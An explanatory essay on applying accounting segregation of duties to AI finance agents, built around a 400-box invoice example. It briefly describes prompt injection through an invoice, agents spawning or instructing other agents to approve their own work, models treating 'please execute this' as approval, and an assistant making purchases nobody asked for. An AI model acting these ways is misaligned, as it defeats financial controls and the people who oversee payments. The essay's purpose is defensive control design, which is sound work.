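# Segregation of duties for AI agents that handle money

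## The accounting rule and the agents it is applied to

Segregation of duties is an accounting rule under which a business divides each transaction among several people so that no one person can both cause a loss and hide it. Usually, one employee approves a payment, another has access to the bank account, and a third keeps the books. Computer security specialists call the same idea separation of duties.

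Accountants developed segregation of duties for human staff. Software companies now design AI agents that can order goods, approve invoices, pay suppliers and post entries to a ledger. These agents are language models that work towards a goal by operating other software. A single agent can easily end up with all the duties that the rule separates. Whether the rule can work for agents as it does for employees depends on what it divides and among whom.

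### The four duties

Authorization is the decision to allow a particular payment. A manager who signs off an invoice authorizes its payment. So does a program that approves any invoice whose unit price is within a set tolerance of the purchase order price. The second example comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), which publishes the most widely used framework for internal control.

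Custody is the practical ability to move money. Anyone who holds the bank login, card number, signing key or checkbook has custody, even if company policy restricts what they may do with it. Record-keeping means entering transactions in the books. Reconciliation means comparing the books with separate evidence, such as a bank statement, and following up any differences. It counts as a check only if someone who did not write the entries does it.

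Lists of the duties vary a little. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the US Congress, names three in *Federal Internal Control Standards*: authority, custody and accounting. COSO similarly lists recording transactions, approving them and handling the asset, and treats reconciliation as a separate control. It makes sense to count reconciliation as a fourth duty, because the comparison is worth little if it is made by the person whose work it is supposed to test.

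Any two of the four can be enough for a loss.

| Duties in one party's hands | Loss the pair allows |
|---|---|
| Authorization and custody | The party approves a payment to itself or to an invented supplier, then sends it. The bookkeeper sees a payment with a valid approval. |
| Authorization and record-keeping | The party enters an invoice for goods that never came and approves it. Whoever holds the bank login pays it in good faith. |
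| Custody and record-keeping | The party takes money and books it as an ordinary expense. |
| Custody and reconciliation | The party takes money and reports that the books and the bank statement agree, or explains the gap away. |
| Authorization and reconciliation | The party approves inflated payments, say to a friend's firm, and passes over them when they turn up on the statement. |
| Record-keeping and reconciliation | The party books a bill twice, the firm pays it twice, and the only check on the entry is its own. A false entry can also cover someone else's theft. |

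Some pairs are more dangerous than others. Someone who holds the money and also keeps the books can hide a theft even from an independent reconciliation if it compares only amounts. They can take $5,000 and record it as office supplies, and the bank statement and ledger will still agree. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) illustrates the rule with the same pair of duties in a supply room, where the employee with access should not also maintain the inventory records. A party that both keeps and reconciles the books cannot take anything directly, but its honest mistakes can keep costing money until someone else checks.

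### Rita Crundwell and the city of Dixon

Rita Crundwell held all four duties in Dixon, Illinois. She began work in the city's finance department in 1970, while still at school, and became comptroller and treasurer in 1983. From then until her arrest in April 2012, she "handled all of the city's finances" (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Pleads Guilty to Federal Fraud Charge*, 2012). She took about $53.7 million from the city, which has fewer than 16,000 inhabitants.

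In December 1990 Crundwell opened a bank account in the city's name that she alone controlled. She called it "RSCDA – Reserve Fund", after the initials of a sewer fund the city did not have. She moved money from the city's real accounts into its Capital Development Fund and from there into the secret account, which she used to pay for her horse-breeding business, houses, vehicles and credit cards. Her final salary was $80,000. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's press release, *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years*, the thefts grew from about $181,000 in 1991 to $5.8 million in 2008.

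Crundwell's transactions on September 8, 2009 show nearly the whole scheme. She wrote checks for $150,000 and $200,000 on two city accounts and deposited both in the Capital Development Fund. Later that day she wrote a $350,000 check on the fund, payable to "Treasurer", and deposited it in the secret account. She explained the payment with a fake State of Illinois invoice for a sewer project. She then moved $225,000 from the secret account to her horse business to cover a check she had already written for a quarter horse.

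She controlled all four duties. She needed no second person's approval for a $350,000 check (authorization). She wrote and deposited the checks herself (custody) and supplied 159 false state invoices to explain them (record-keeping). She also collected the city's mail, so the bank statements for the secret account reached nobody else (reconciliation). When she was away, she had a relative or a colleague pick out her letters.

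Dixon had auditors, and the false invoices were meant to deceive them. An auditor who tests a payment against an invoice learns nothing if the payer also wrote the invoice. The scheme was uncovered in 2011 because Crundwell took twelve weeks of unpaid vacation on top of her four paid weeks, and the employee standing in for her asked the bank for all of the city's statements. These included an account that was missing from the city's books. An ordinary reconciliation would not have found it, because it starts from the accounts in the books. The employee showed the account to the mayor, who went to the FBI that October, according to Shaw Local's *Biden commutes prison sentence of Rita Crundwell* (2024). Crundwell pleaded guilty to wire fraud and in February 2013 was sentenced to 19 years and 7 months. She left prison in August 2021, and President Biden commuted her sentence in December 2024.

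A single extreme case gives some idea of how long a theft can last when the thief handles the evidence against them, but it doesn't show how often concentrated duties end in theft.

### Controls that prevent, detect or compensate

Accountants sort controls by when they act. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, distinguishes two kinds in *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing those companies' internal controls. Preventive controls, such as a second signature on a check, aim to stop an error or fraud from occurring. Detective controls, such as a monthly comparison of the ledger with the bank statement, aim to find one that has already occurred.

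Segregation of duties is mostly a preventive control. The University of Colorado (2008) classifies it as one, and its policy calls for at least two people to be involved in every fiscal transaction, ideally before it happens. Reconciliation is the exception among the four duties because it can only be done after the transaction.

The difference matters because money is hard to recover once it has left. By the day Crundwell was sentenced, US marshals had raised about $12.4 million by selling about 400 horses and her vehicles, jewelry and motor home. That was less than a quarter of what she took, though her real estate had yet to be sold. GAO advises managers to consider preventive controls first, because they usually cost less for what they achieve, and to speed up detective controls where prevention is impossible.

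A control's precision also matters. COSO compares a purchasing manager who reviews every purchase above $1 million with a program that covers every order but checks only the price, using a master list. The manager's review limits the size of a single error but lets all smaller purchases through.

Small organizations often have too few people to divide the duties at all. They then rely on compensating controls (COSO calls them alternative control activities), which are later or different checks that make up for the missing division. In one of COSO's examples, an optical manufacturer has two purchasing clerks who can each prepare, authorize and issue orders of up to $5,000 alone. The company keeps this arrangement but adds checks by other employees. An inventory clerk tracks stock, a receiving clerk reports unusual movements, a payables clerk matches each invoice to an order and a delivery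 record before the firm pays, and a controller reviews every purchase priced more than 10% above the average cost.

Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor can accept a later check as a compensating control only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could matter to the accounts. The review by the comptroller's colleague in Dixon would not have qualified, because it was unplanned and came two decades late.

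### The rule in COSO's framework and in US law

COSO published its framework in 1992, revised it in 2013 and added guidance on generative AI in 2026. Segregation of duties falls under Principle 10, on choosing control activities, which says that management should separate incompatible duties or find alternatives where that is impractical. COSO says this reduces both fraud and error. Its example of fraud is a manager who authorizes credit sales, keeps the customers' accounts and handles their cash payments, and so could invent a sale without anyone noticing.

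The rule appears less directly in American law. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 requires public companies to maintain internal accounting controls. The Act's four aims for these controls, now in the U.S. Code (2011), correspond closely to the four duties. Transactions must follow management's authorization. The company must record them well enough to prepare its financial statements and account for its assets. Access to assets also requires management's authorization. At reasonable intervals, the company must compare its records with its existing assets and act on any differences.

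Nothing in that list requires different people to do these things, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 did not add such a requirement. Section 404 of the Act (*15 USC 7262*) requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year. The rule that implements it, *Controls and procedures* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires management to judge those controls by a recognized framework issued by a suitable body after public comment. The auditor uses the same framework as management, and the model opinion in the PCAOB's standard uses COSO's as its example. So the statutes require "reasonable assurance" that the accounts are sound and the assets safe, but the instruction to split duties comes from the framework.

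A company can let software approve and pay invoices without breaking any rule about the number of employees in the process, but it must still show that its controls achieve the four aims. Both COSO and the PCAOB warn that collusion and management override can defeat controls that appear sound.

COSO's framework also holds that automated controls tend to be more reliable than manual ones, because human judgment and error affect them less. Its examples are programs that follow fixed rules, such as comparing prices or checking that a billing address matches the customer file. A program like this gives the same answer each time it processes the same invoice, and a programmer can read the code to see why. An agent is also automated but does not work this way, so applying COSO's claim to agents requires further argument.

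### Agents, tool calls and credentials

A language model by itself only produces text. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee, 2026) describes agents as extending such models by letting them observe an environment, reason about goals and use tools.

The developer gives the model a list of tools with a description of each, such as one that looks up a purchase order and one that sends a payment. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, known as a tool call. A call to the payment tool, for example, names the tool, an amount and an account number. An ordinary program outside the model reads the request, carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. The model then produces its next step, and this repeats until the task is finished. The model has no direct access to the bank, so the payments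 it can make depend on which requests the surrounding software will carry out.

To make a request to a bank, the software needs a credential, which is a password, key or digital token that proves to another system who is asking. The bank checks the credential and its permissions, but it cannot tell whether a treasurer, a script or a language model composed the request. It treats whoever holds the credential as the identity the credential belongs to, so an agent that holds it can do anything that identity is permitted to do.

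Two weaknesses of language models matter a good deal when the models can use tools. The first is hallucination, which is a confident statement of something false. A model asked for a supplier's account number that it does not have may invent one with the right number of digits that belongs to no one, or to a stranger. The second is prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants text in material the agent will read so that the agent treats it as an instruction, such as a line in an invoice telling the reader to mark the invoice as already approved. The attack is possible because the model receives both its operator's instructions and the contents of an incoming email as text, with no reliable barrier between them.

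Suppose a firm connects one agent to its email, purchasing system, ledger and bank. The agent reads an emailed invoice and marks it approved in the purchasing system, which is authorization. It sends the payment through the bank connection, which is custody. It posts the payment to the ledger, which is record-keeping. At the end of the month it downloads the bank statement, compares it with the entries it made, and reports the result as a reconciliation. A firm can give one agent all these duties without anyone deciding to, by adding one convenient connection at a time.

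Some companies use software to catch such combinations among their staff. In another of COSO's cases, an access-management program refuses to give any one user a set of rights that should not go together, and regularly scans existing accounts for conflicts. With an agent this works if the agent has a single account with all the rights, because the conflict is then visible in one place. It may not work if the agent has four accounts, one for each system. Each of them looks harmless, and the conflict exists only in the agent that uses them all. (Replacing the one agent with four raises the question of what makes two agents two parties.)

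The trade-press article *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (PYMNTS, October 2026) argues that the largest risk from a finance agent is its authority rather than its hallucinations, because an agent that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments can collapse a company's controls "into one identity". The article doesn't measure either risk, and it may separate them too sharply, since an agent's authority is what lets a hallucinated account number become a lost payment. But it describes the danger correctly. An agent with all three powers has the kind of control over payments that Crundwell had in Dixon, and it can lose money without a motive like hers.

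### Finance agents in 2026

Published accounts of finance agents from 2026 tend to describe designs and tests more fully than daily operation. SAP, the German maker of business software, has announced a plan for more than 200 specialized agents to work across companies' business processes. Dhanyamraju and his co-authors at SAP tested how well a coordinating program could direct that many agents. They built 200 mock agents covering seven areas of business, including finance and procurement, and ran 208 scenarios drawn from the company's research on how its customers might use agents. The tests involved no real money or ledger, and they caution that their results do not show that the system is ready for production. The arrangement is interesting for segregation of duties because it spreads the work over many specialists but has one coordinator choose which of them to call.

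*AccountAgent* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an accounting assistant that reads more than thirty types of receipt, extracts the amounts, tax rates and suppliers, and generates the bookkeeping entries. When purchased goods reach the warehouse, it starts the process for paying the supplier without anyone passing on the data. The design keeps the traditional segregation of duties, so no single role can both record and approve a transaction. A person must also confirm the closing of an accounting period or the filing of a tax return. The paper describes the system's architecture and functions but does not report a trial in a working finance department, so it is better evidence of what designers think such a system needs than of how well the separation works in practice.

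In October 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed security incidents involving their own models, Alexis (2026) collected experts' views for chief financial officers in *Why AI agents go rogue*. The experts urged companies to assess the risks and safeguards before giving agents access to critical systems. Navrina Singh, who heads the AI governance company Credo AI, warned against assuming that an agent will behave as intended just because it has instructions or has passed an initial safety test.

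### An invoice for 400 boxes

The following transaction serves as the example from here on. A firm orders 400 boxes from a supplier at $120 each, but only 380 arrive. The firm then receives an invoice for the full $48,000, along with an email saying that the supplier's bank account has changed.

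## Why splitting duties works, and what counts as two parties

Segregation of duties makes thefts and costly mistakes hard to hide if six things are true:

1. A concealed loss needs at least two duties.
2. Different parties hold those duties.
3. The parties do not make the same mistake.
4. One deception does not fool them all.
5. Cooperating to cheat is costly for them.
6. Nobody can set the rule aside unseen.

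A party is anything that counts as one holder of duties under the rule, such as a person, a software account, a running agent or a model.

Premises 1 and 2 together imply that no single party can both cause a loss and hide it. A loss can then stay hidden only if several parties fail together or someone removes the division between them. Two parties might make the same error, believe the same lie or agree to steal, or a manager might order both to ignore the rule. Premises 3 to 6 exclude these possibilities.

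Premise 3 concerns error. Premises 4, 5 and 6 mainly concern fraud by outsiders who deceive staff, employees who conspire and managers who override controls. Premises 1 and 2 matter for both error and fraud, and are the easiest to test because a firm can check how it has divided the work and who holds each permission without knowing how accurate or honest anyone is.

### Whether a hidden loss takes two duties

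Someone with a single duty can easily cause a loss. For example, an employee with the bank login can send money anywhere. But according to premise 1, other people will then notice in their own work that the payment has no approval, or that it appears on the bank statement but not in the books.

A firm usually cannot verify directly that its records match the real world, so it checks indirectly, by splitting each operation into parts and having a different person carry out each part. In 1987, David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, gave this as a general reason for splitting duties. *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990), by the computer security specialists Nash and Poland, summarizes their reasoning.

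Splitting duties can still fail to prevent a loss. Suppose four employees each hold one duty when the invoice for 400 boxes arrives. The approver compares it with the purchase order, and both show 400 boxes at $120. The treasurer sends $48,000, the bookkeeper records the same amount, and the reconciler finds it on the bank statement. The firm has paid $2,400 for 20 boxes that never came. Only the warehouse's count shows the loss, and none of the four employees looked at it.

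A dishonest approver could exploit the same gap. If a friend of hers runs the supplier, she can approve the inflated invoice and take a share of the $2,400 without touching the bank account or the books.

Premise 1 holds only if the parties have evidence from different sources and compare it. Dixon's auditors were separate from Rita Crundwell, but they tested her payments against invoices that she had written.

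The same reasoning applies whether the parties are people or AI agents. An agent that approves invoices against purchase orders will pay for the missing boxes just as an employee would, and giving the approver the delivery record fixes the problem in both cases. Premise 2 is harder to apply to agents because it assumes that we can tell when two parties are different.

### Formal versions of the rule

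*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for secure computers. One is separation of privilege: a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. Banks apply this principle to safe-deposit boxes, and armed forces apply it to nuclear weapons, which fire only if two people each give the correct command. When each key has a different holder, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to defeat the protection. Those three dangers correspond closely to premises 3, 4 and 5.

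Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the holders of the two keys could be programs, organizations or individuals, so the idea of software as a party is much older than AI agents. Their principle differs a little from the accounting rule, which gives the parties different jobs and so makes it more likely that they will see different evidence. Two managers who sign the same payment hold two keys, but they do the same job and may both rely on the same invoice.

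Clark and Wilson adapted the idea to bookkeeping. In their model, users can change the books only by running certified procedures, which are programs that someone has examined and found to keep the books consistent. A procedure for posting an invoice, for example, always debits one account and credits another by the same amount. The system also keeps a list of triples, each naming a user, a procedure and the data that user may run it on. One triple might let Maria run the approval procedure on supplier invoices. The system blocks any operation not on the list.

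Agents fit this model fairly well if we treat the agent as the user and its tools as the procedures. An agent with a tool for posting invoices can post them only in the way the tool allows. But an agent that can write its own database commands is outside the model, because nobody has certified the commands it composes on the spot.

Clark and Wilson's list can express two kinds of separation. Under static separation, each person has a fixed job. Nash and Poland describe a purchasing department in which clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify the goods and prices, supervisors authorize payment, and nobody does another group's work.

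Real firms, they point out, are more flexible. An officer with nothing to do will help enter a backlog of invoices, and a supervisor may verify a complicated one. But no officer verifies an invoice that he entered himself. Dynamic separation allows this flexibility by checking who has already worked on the particular transaction. Nash and Poland's version has two conditions. A party may carry out a step on a transaction only if:

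- the party has permission to carry out that kind of step on that transaction, and
- the party has carried out no other step on the same transaction.

To write the second condition in symbols, let H(t) be the history of transaction t, a list of (step, party) pairs for the completed steps. Party p may carry out step s only if H(t) contains no pair (s′, p) with s′ ≠ s.

To apply this condition, the software needs access to the history. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, observed that the signatures on a paper form record its history, whereas a database usually keeps the history in a separate log. He proposed storing the history in the record instead. In his example, Tom prepares a check voucher, Dick approves it and Harry issues the check. If Tom tries to issue the check, the system finds his name on the voucher and refuses. Tom may still issue checks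 for vouchers that other people prepared.

Sandhu applied the rule to vouchers but not to every entry in an account. An account can receive hundreds of debits and credits, so a firm with a few dozen clerks would soon run out of people who had never worked on it.

Here is the rule applied to the invoice, with two agents and two employees:

| Event | Steps recorded on the invoice | Effect of the rule |
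|---|---|---|
| Agent A enters 400 boxes and $48,000 | Enter: A | A cannot verify, authorize or pay |
| Agent B finds that only 380 boxes arrived and returns the invoice | Enter: A | Nobody can authorize yet, because no verification is complete |
| Agent A enters the corrected amount, $45,600 | Enter: A | A may repeat its own step |
| Agent B verifies the corrected invoice | Enter: A; verify: B | B cannot authorize or pay |
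| A supervisor authorizes payment | Enter: A; verify: B; authorize: supervisor | The supervisor cannot pay |
| The treasurer sends $45,600 | All four steps, with four names | The history is complete |

Although Agent B has the right amount, it has to return the invoice. If B entered $45,600 itself, it would be verifying its own figure.

In Nash and Poland's design, when a change to the data invalidates earlier steps, the system also erases the names beside those steps, and someone must do them again. So if anyone acts on the email about the supplier's new bank account and changes the account number after verification, the invoice must be verified again. The rule stops the earlier verification from counting for the new account, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether that account is genuine.

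The US standards agency NIST includes the rule as control AC-5 in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. An organization must identify the duties that need separating and set its access permissions accordingly. In its commentary, NIST adds that the people who administer access should not also run the audit functions, and warns that violations can span several systems, as with the agent that has four separate accounts.

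AC-5 refers to the duties of "individuals", and its commentary refers to "different individuals or roles". The next control in the catalogue, which limits access to what a task needs, mentions software acting on someone's behalf, but AC-5 and its commentary do not. A firm could therefore give one agent the role of preparer and another the role of approver, and argue that it had met AC-5.

NIST intends to publish guidance on applying its controls to agents. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists single-agent and multi-agent systems among the proposed uses. (The title follows a September 2026 executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage.) In October 2026, predictive AI was the only use with an available outline, so there was no official interpretation of AC-5, the separation of duties control,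 for agents.

### When two agents are two parties

All these versions require different users, and computers recognize users by their accounts. Saltzer and Schroeder call the holder of permissions a principal and treat it as the unit of accountability. With human staff, a principal is usually one person, although Saltzer and Schroeder allow several people to share one. Several agents, however, may use one bank login, so the bank's records show a single party. One agent may also use several logins, so an invoice's history shows several parties where there is only one.

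In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) count parties by what they can do. For a given outcome, they look for every group of participants that can bring it about but could not do so without every member. The size of the smallest such group is the number of parties that must act together. In their banking example, a case handler with no access to payments cannot compensate a client. If the handler gets direct access, the smallest group has one member, and if a reviewer must approve each payment, it has two.

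The protection on our invoice depends on the smallest number of parties that can get $48,000 out of the bank. The normal route may need four, but one agent is enough if a forgotten refund tool lets it send money to any account.

Chen and colleagues applied their measure to three coding agents, using a list of 599 outcomes such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace. In two modes of OpenAI's Codex, 279 of the 597 achievable outcomes needed both the agent and a reviewer. In the Full Access mode, the agent could achieve all 599 alone. Switching to Full Access therefore made only two more outcomes achievable, but it meant that none of them needed a second party.

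The measure gives both Codex modes the same score, although the reviewer was a human in one and a language model in the other. It counts participants whose contributions can be told apart, whether or not they would catch each other's mistakes. It therefore tests premise 2 well but does not test premises 3 to 5.

Designers can separate agents in at least five ways. A session here means one run of a model, with its own accumulated text. An operator is the person or organization that configures an agent.

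| The maker and checker have different... | What this prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in one session | The agent skipping the check because nobody asked for it | The checker has read everything the maker read and can use the same tools |
| Sessions | The maker's false conclusions passing automatically to the checker | Both sessions can use the same bank login |
| Accounts | The maker carrying out steps that only the checker's account permits | One session may hold both passwords |
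| Models | Mistakes and tricks that affect only one of the models | Either model may still have every permission |
| Operators | One person reconfiguring both agents | The operators may conspire, or both copy the same faulty setup |

Giving one model two prompts is the weakest way to separate duties. Telling a model that has just entered an invoice to act as its approver changes the model's instructions but not what it can do. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) told three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous computer operation, then gave them requests to judge. They allowed 349 of 447 dangerous operations (78.1%). One model treated the words "please execute this" as the approval. The models judged commands rather than payments and did not play maker and checker, so the figure may not apply to payments. It is still a good reason not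 to rely on a prompt to keep duties apart.

Running the maker and checker in separate sessions does more. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes a permanent agent that keeps the user's data and a temporary agent for each task that involves outsiders. If a planted instruction takes over the temporary agent, the instruction's influence should end with the task. Likewise, a checker in a fresh session would not inherit the maker's conclusion that the supplier's email is genuine, though it could reach the same conclusion by reading the same email.

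Separate accounts are the only split of the five that the bank can enforce. If the maker's account isn't allowed to make payments, the bank will refuse any payment it attempts, even when an attacker completely controls the model. But this protection disappears if the maker can also use the payer's password.

Using one of these five ways of separating agents does not guarantee the ones before it. For example, two sessions can share an account, and one session can use two accounts. To satisfy premise 2, a firm needs separate sessions and separate accounts, and must keep each session from using the other's credentials. Two copies of the same model can meet this standard. Using different models may help with premises 3 and 4, though different models can also make the same mistakes.

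Separate operators matter because whoever configures the agents can control all of them indirectly. In 1990, Sandhu considered a similar case, in which programs rather than clerks made the decisions. He wanted three programs to prepare, approve and issue checks, with no programmer able to modify all three. Some specialists thought a single program could do all three steps, provided its programmer did not also use it. For agents, the nearest equivalent to Sandhu's rule would be to prevent any one engineer from changing the prompts, models and tools of all three agents (the maker, the checker and the payer).

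*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) applies segregation of duties to the rules that decide what agents may do. One person drafts a rule, and two others must sign it before it takes effect. The agents cannot write to where the rules are stored. An attacker who controls an agent would therefore also need to compromise two human identities to change the rules.

### Agents that start or instruct other agents

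In an office, the difficulty with dynamic separation is often a shortage of people. Nash and Poland describe a lunch break when the only employee present who is authorized to do the next step has already worked on the transaction. They warn that if the system simply refuses, staff will borrow each other's passwords. They propose letting another qualified employee repeat the earlier step and sign for it. That employee takes over responsibility for the earlier step, and the first employee can then do the next one.

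Agents have the opposite problem, because a program can create a new party in seconds. Suppose agent A has entered the invoice for 400 boxes and can start other agents. The dynamic rule stops A from verifying the invoice, so A starts agent B, tells it that the full delivery has arrived and instructs it to verify. B has its own session and account, has permission to verify and has done nothing else on this transaction. Both of Nash and Poland's conditions hold. A then starts agent C to authorize the payment in the same way. The invoice now shows three names, but A has in effect made all three decisions.

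This can happen even if A is honest. It may have misread the delivery record and be delegating the remaining work efficiently. A also doesn't need to create B and C if they are existing agents that treat its messages as instructions. According to an industry analysis quoted by Jing, a human cannot approve their own request, but agents can "by routing through each other".

Chen and colleagues distinguish authority replication, which adds another party that can act alone, from authority separation, which adds a party whose participation is necessary. They found that Codex's child agents replicate the authority of the agent that starts them.

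To score an individual agent, they find, for each outcome, the smallest group that includes the agent and can bring the outcome about with no unnecessary members. The agent gets 1 point for a group of one, 1/2 for a group of two, and so on, and its score is the total divided by the number of outcomes. In the Codex mode that asks the human user for approval, the main agent can achieve 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user, so its score is (318 + 279/2)/599, or 0.764. A child agent also scores 0.764, and the parent's score does not fall. Agents like these would give a firm more parties able to make a payment without increasing the number needed to make one.

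A stricter version of premise 2 would also count indirect powers. Saltzer and Schroeder make a similar point about files. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could read a file, one must check whether he has access now, whether he can change who has access, and whether he can change who may make that change. In the same way, an agent's duties should include any it can exercise through agents it starts or instructs. By this count, agent A in our example holds three duties, and the firm has not separated them.

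*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by Amazon researchers that deals with part of this problem. Each agent the system runs has a grant, a record of what it may do, such as which folders it can change and which websites it can reach. A human writes the first grant. An agent with the right to start other agents can issue grants to them but never to itself, and the system refuses any request to give a new agent more than its parent has. The researchers wrote the system in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs about a program, and proved that the system's checks enforce these limits when one agent starts another.

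L3M is for software work, but the same limits could apply to a bank credential. They would stop a purchasing agent that cannot pay from creating a child agent that can. Without such limits, an agent could obtain any duty it lacks by creating another agent to hold it.

However, the limits alone do not separate duties. Since a child's grant cannot exceed its parent's, an agent that creates both a maker and a payer must have the powers of both. Neither child is therefore separate from the parent, though the two may be separate from each other. Dividing the work between them can still be worthwhile, because a maker hijacked through a malicious invoice cannot pay it. But if a false email deceives the parent, the parent can direct both children or do both jobs itself.

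To prevent this, a human has to give the two powers to different agents at the start, with no agent above both. L3M leaves that decision to the human. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that the software lets someone give one agent both private source code and access to any website. They build in some divisions for every agent, such as the ban on granting itself permissions, and offer others only as patterns a designer may use. L3M also has a second model review risky actions. By default this is a smaller model, or the agent's own model if nobody has configured a smaller one.

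An older device suggests a way to adapt the dynamic rule. Nash and Poland describe the RGL250, a hand-held unit that banks used to authenticate payment instructions. It recognized up to twelve authorizing officers, divided into a Green team and a Yellow team. Each instruction needed one officer from each team, so Green officers could not authorize a payment on their own, however many of them agreed.

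Agents could have teams too. People would set up the first agent in each team, and every other agent would belong to the team of the agent that started it. The second condition of the dynamic rule would then require that nobody from the same team had carried out another step on the transaction. If agent A is Green and starts a hundred helpers, they would all be Green, and none could verify A's invoice.

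This would not stop A from influencing an existing Yellow agent through messages. L3M limits such contact by preventing agents with the same parent from writing to each other unless their grants allow it. But a checker must receive at least the invoice, and whoever supplies the checker's information can mislead it. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* notes that fixed rules will also give the wrong answer if an agent supplies false facts. It proposes having another component confirm the facts that matter, or having the checking software collect them itself. In our example, the checker should get the count of 380 boxes directly from the warehouse system, regardless of what A has told it.

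## Authorization: who approves a payment, and what exactly is approved

A purchasing agent's "authorization" might be permission to use the payment tool, to spend up to a limit, to pay one invoice or to buy what a customer asked for. A firm that confuses these can believe that somebody approved a particular payment when nobody did.

| What people call authorization | Example | What it leaves open |
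|---|---|---|
| Standing permission | The agent's account may send payment requests to the bank | Which payments it should send |
| Spending policy | The agent may pay listed suppliers up to $5,000 per invoice | Whether a given invoice is correct |
| Approval of one payment | A supervisor approves $45,600 for this invoice, to this account | Whether the payment that leaves is the one she saw |
| Proof that the customer wanted it | A signed record shows that the customer ordered 400 boxes from this seller | Whether the boxes arrived |

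Segregation of duties requires approval of each individual payment. A spending policy can provide that approval only when a person or program applies it to the specific invoice.

*SoK* (Mao, Wang et al., 2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, distinguishes four levels of autonomy. At Level 0 the agent only gives advice. At Level 1 it makes pre-approved kinds of payment within strict limits, and people approve exceptions. At Level 2 it pays within a policy, and people review its work periodically. At Level 3 people set only the goals and constraints. From Level 2 upwards no person approves individual payments, so if the policy is vague, nobody decides whether an invoice is right.

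People tend to write vague policies. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which nobody had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision.

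When the assistant asked for approval, the group that had set rules approved 133 of 199 unrequested actions (66.8%). A group that had set no rules and had to decide on every action approved 96 of 238 (40.3%). The reason for the difference is unclear, partly because Yan put the later recruits in the rule-setting group instead of assigning people at random. A company's controller would also write narrower rules than "ask before spending money". The study does show that a written policy can still leave nearly every decision to whoever answers the prompts.

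### The three-way match

For supplier invoices, accountants use a narrower rule called the three-way match, which requires comparing the purchase order, the delivery record and the invoice before the firm pays.

| | Purchase order | Delivery record | Invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 400 | 380 | 400 |
| Price per box | $120 | – | $120 |
| Total | $48,000 | – | $48,000 |

In its simplest form, the firm pays for the smallest of the three quantities at the lower of the two prices:

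payable = min(ordered, delivered, invoiced) × min(order price, invoice price)

Here that is 380 × $120 = $45,600, so the invoice is $2,400 too high.

The match must also account for earlier payments. If the price stays the same, the firm can apply the formula to running totals and subtract what it has already paid. If the supplier sends the same invoice again, the formula gives 380 × $120 − $45,600 = $0. Once the other 20 boxes arrive and the supplier bills for them, it gives 400 × $120 − $45,600 = $2,400.

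Fixed rules can do all of this arithmetic. They can also check whether the purchase order exists, whether the firm has already paid an invoice with this number, and whether the bank account is the one on file. They cannot determine why 20 boxes are missing or whether the warehouse miscounted. A rule can refuse to pay the new account given in the email because it differs from the one on file, but someone has to phone the supplier, on a number the firm already had, to find out whether the change is real.

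A correct formula still gives a wrong answer if a model gives it wrong figures. *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (Chua, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes a system that reduces this risk by keeping payment details out of the model's text. The system, a project of Singapore Management University and Mastercard, checks and stores the card number a user enters, and later steps read the stored number instead of relying on a model to repeat it. In 1,000 simulated requests, the best model succeeded at least 99.6% of the time on each of four kinds of task. The test measured whether a request reached the right procedure and saved the right details, not whether anyone should have made the payment. Storing a number also doesn't correct it if it was wrong when entered.

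The same design suits our invoice. The matching software can take the order from the purchasing system, the count from the warehouse system and the account number from the supplier file, so the model supplies only the quantity and price on the invoice. If it reads either one too high, the payable amount stays at $45,600, because the formula takes the lowest figure.

### A payment gate as approver

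The match is one rule that a payment gate can apply. A payment gate is ordinary software outside the model that allows, refuses or escalates each proposed payment by fixed rules. A major advantage is that an agent cannot change its decisions by arguing. Like COSO's price-checking program, it is also predictable and easy to inspect.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends that such a gate apply its refusal rules first, then its automatic approvals, and send everything else to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. If a payment gate approved small amounts first, a $200 invoice with an unknown bank account would go through before the gate checked the account.

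A gate also needs a rule for missing evidence. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built a monitor with three verdicts: allowed, violation and unknown. Their gate blocks both violations and unknowns. In their tests, it cut the share of runs in which one agent caused a forbidden effect from 43.3% to 5.0%. In our example, if the warehouse system is down, the delivery count is unknown, so the gate should hold the invoice.

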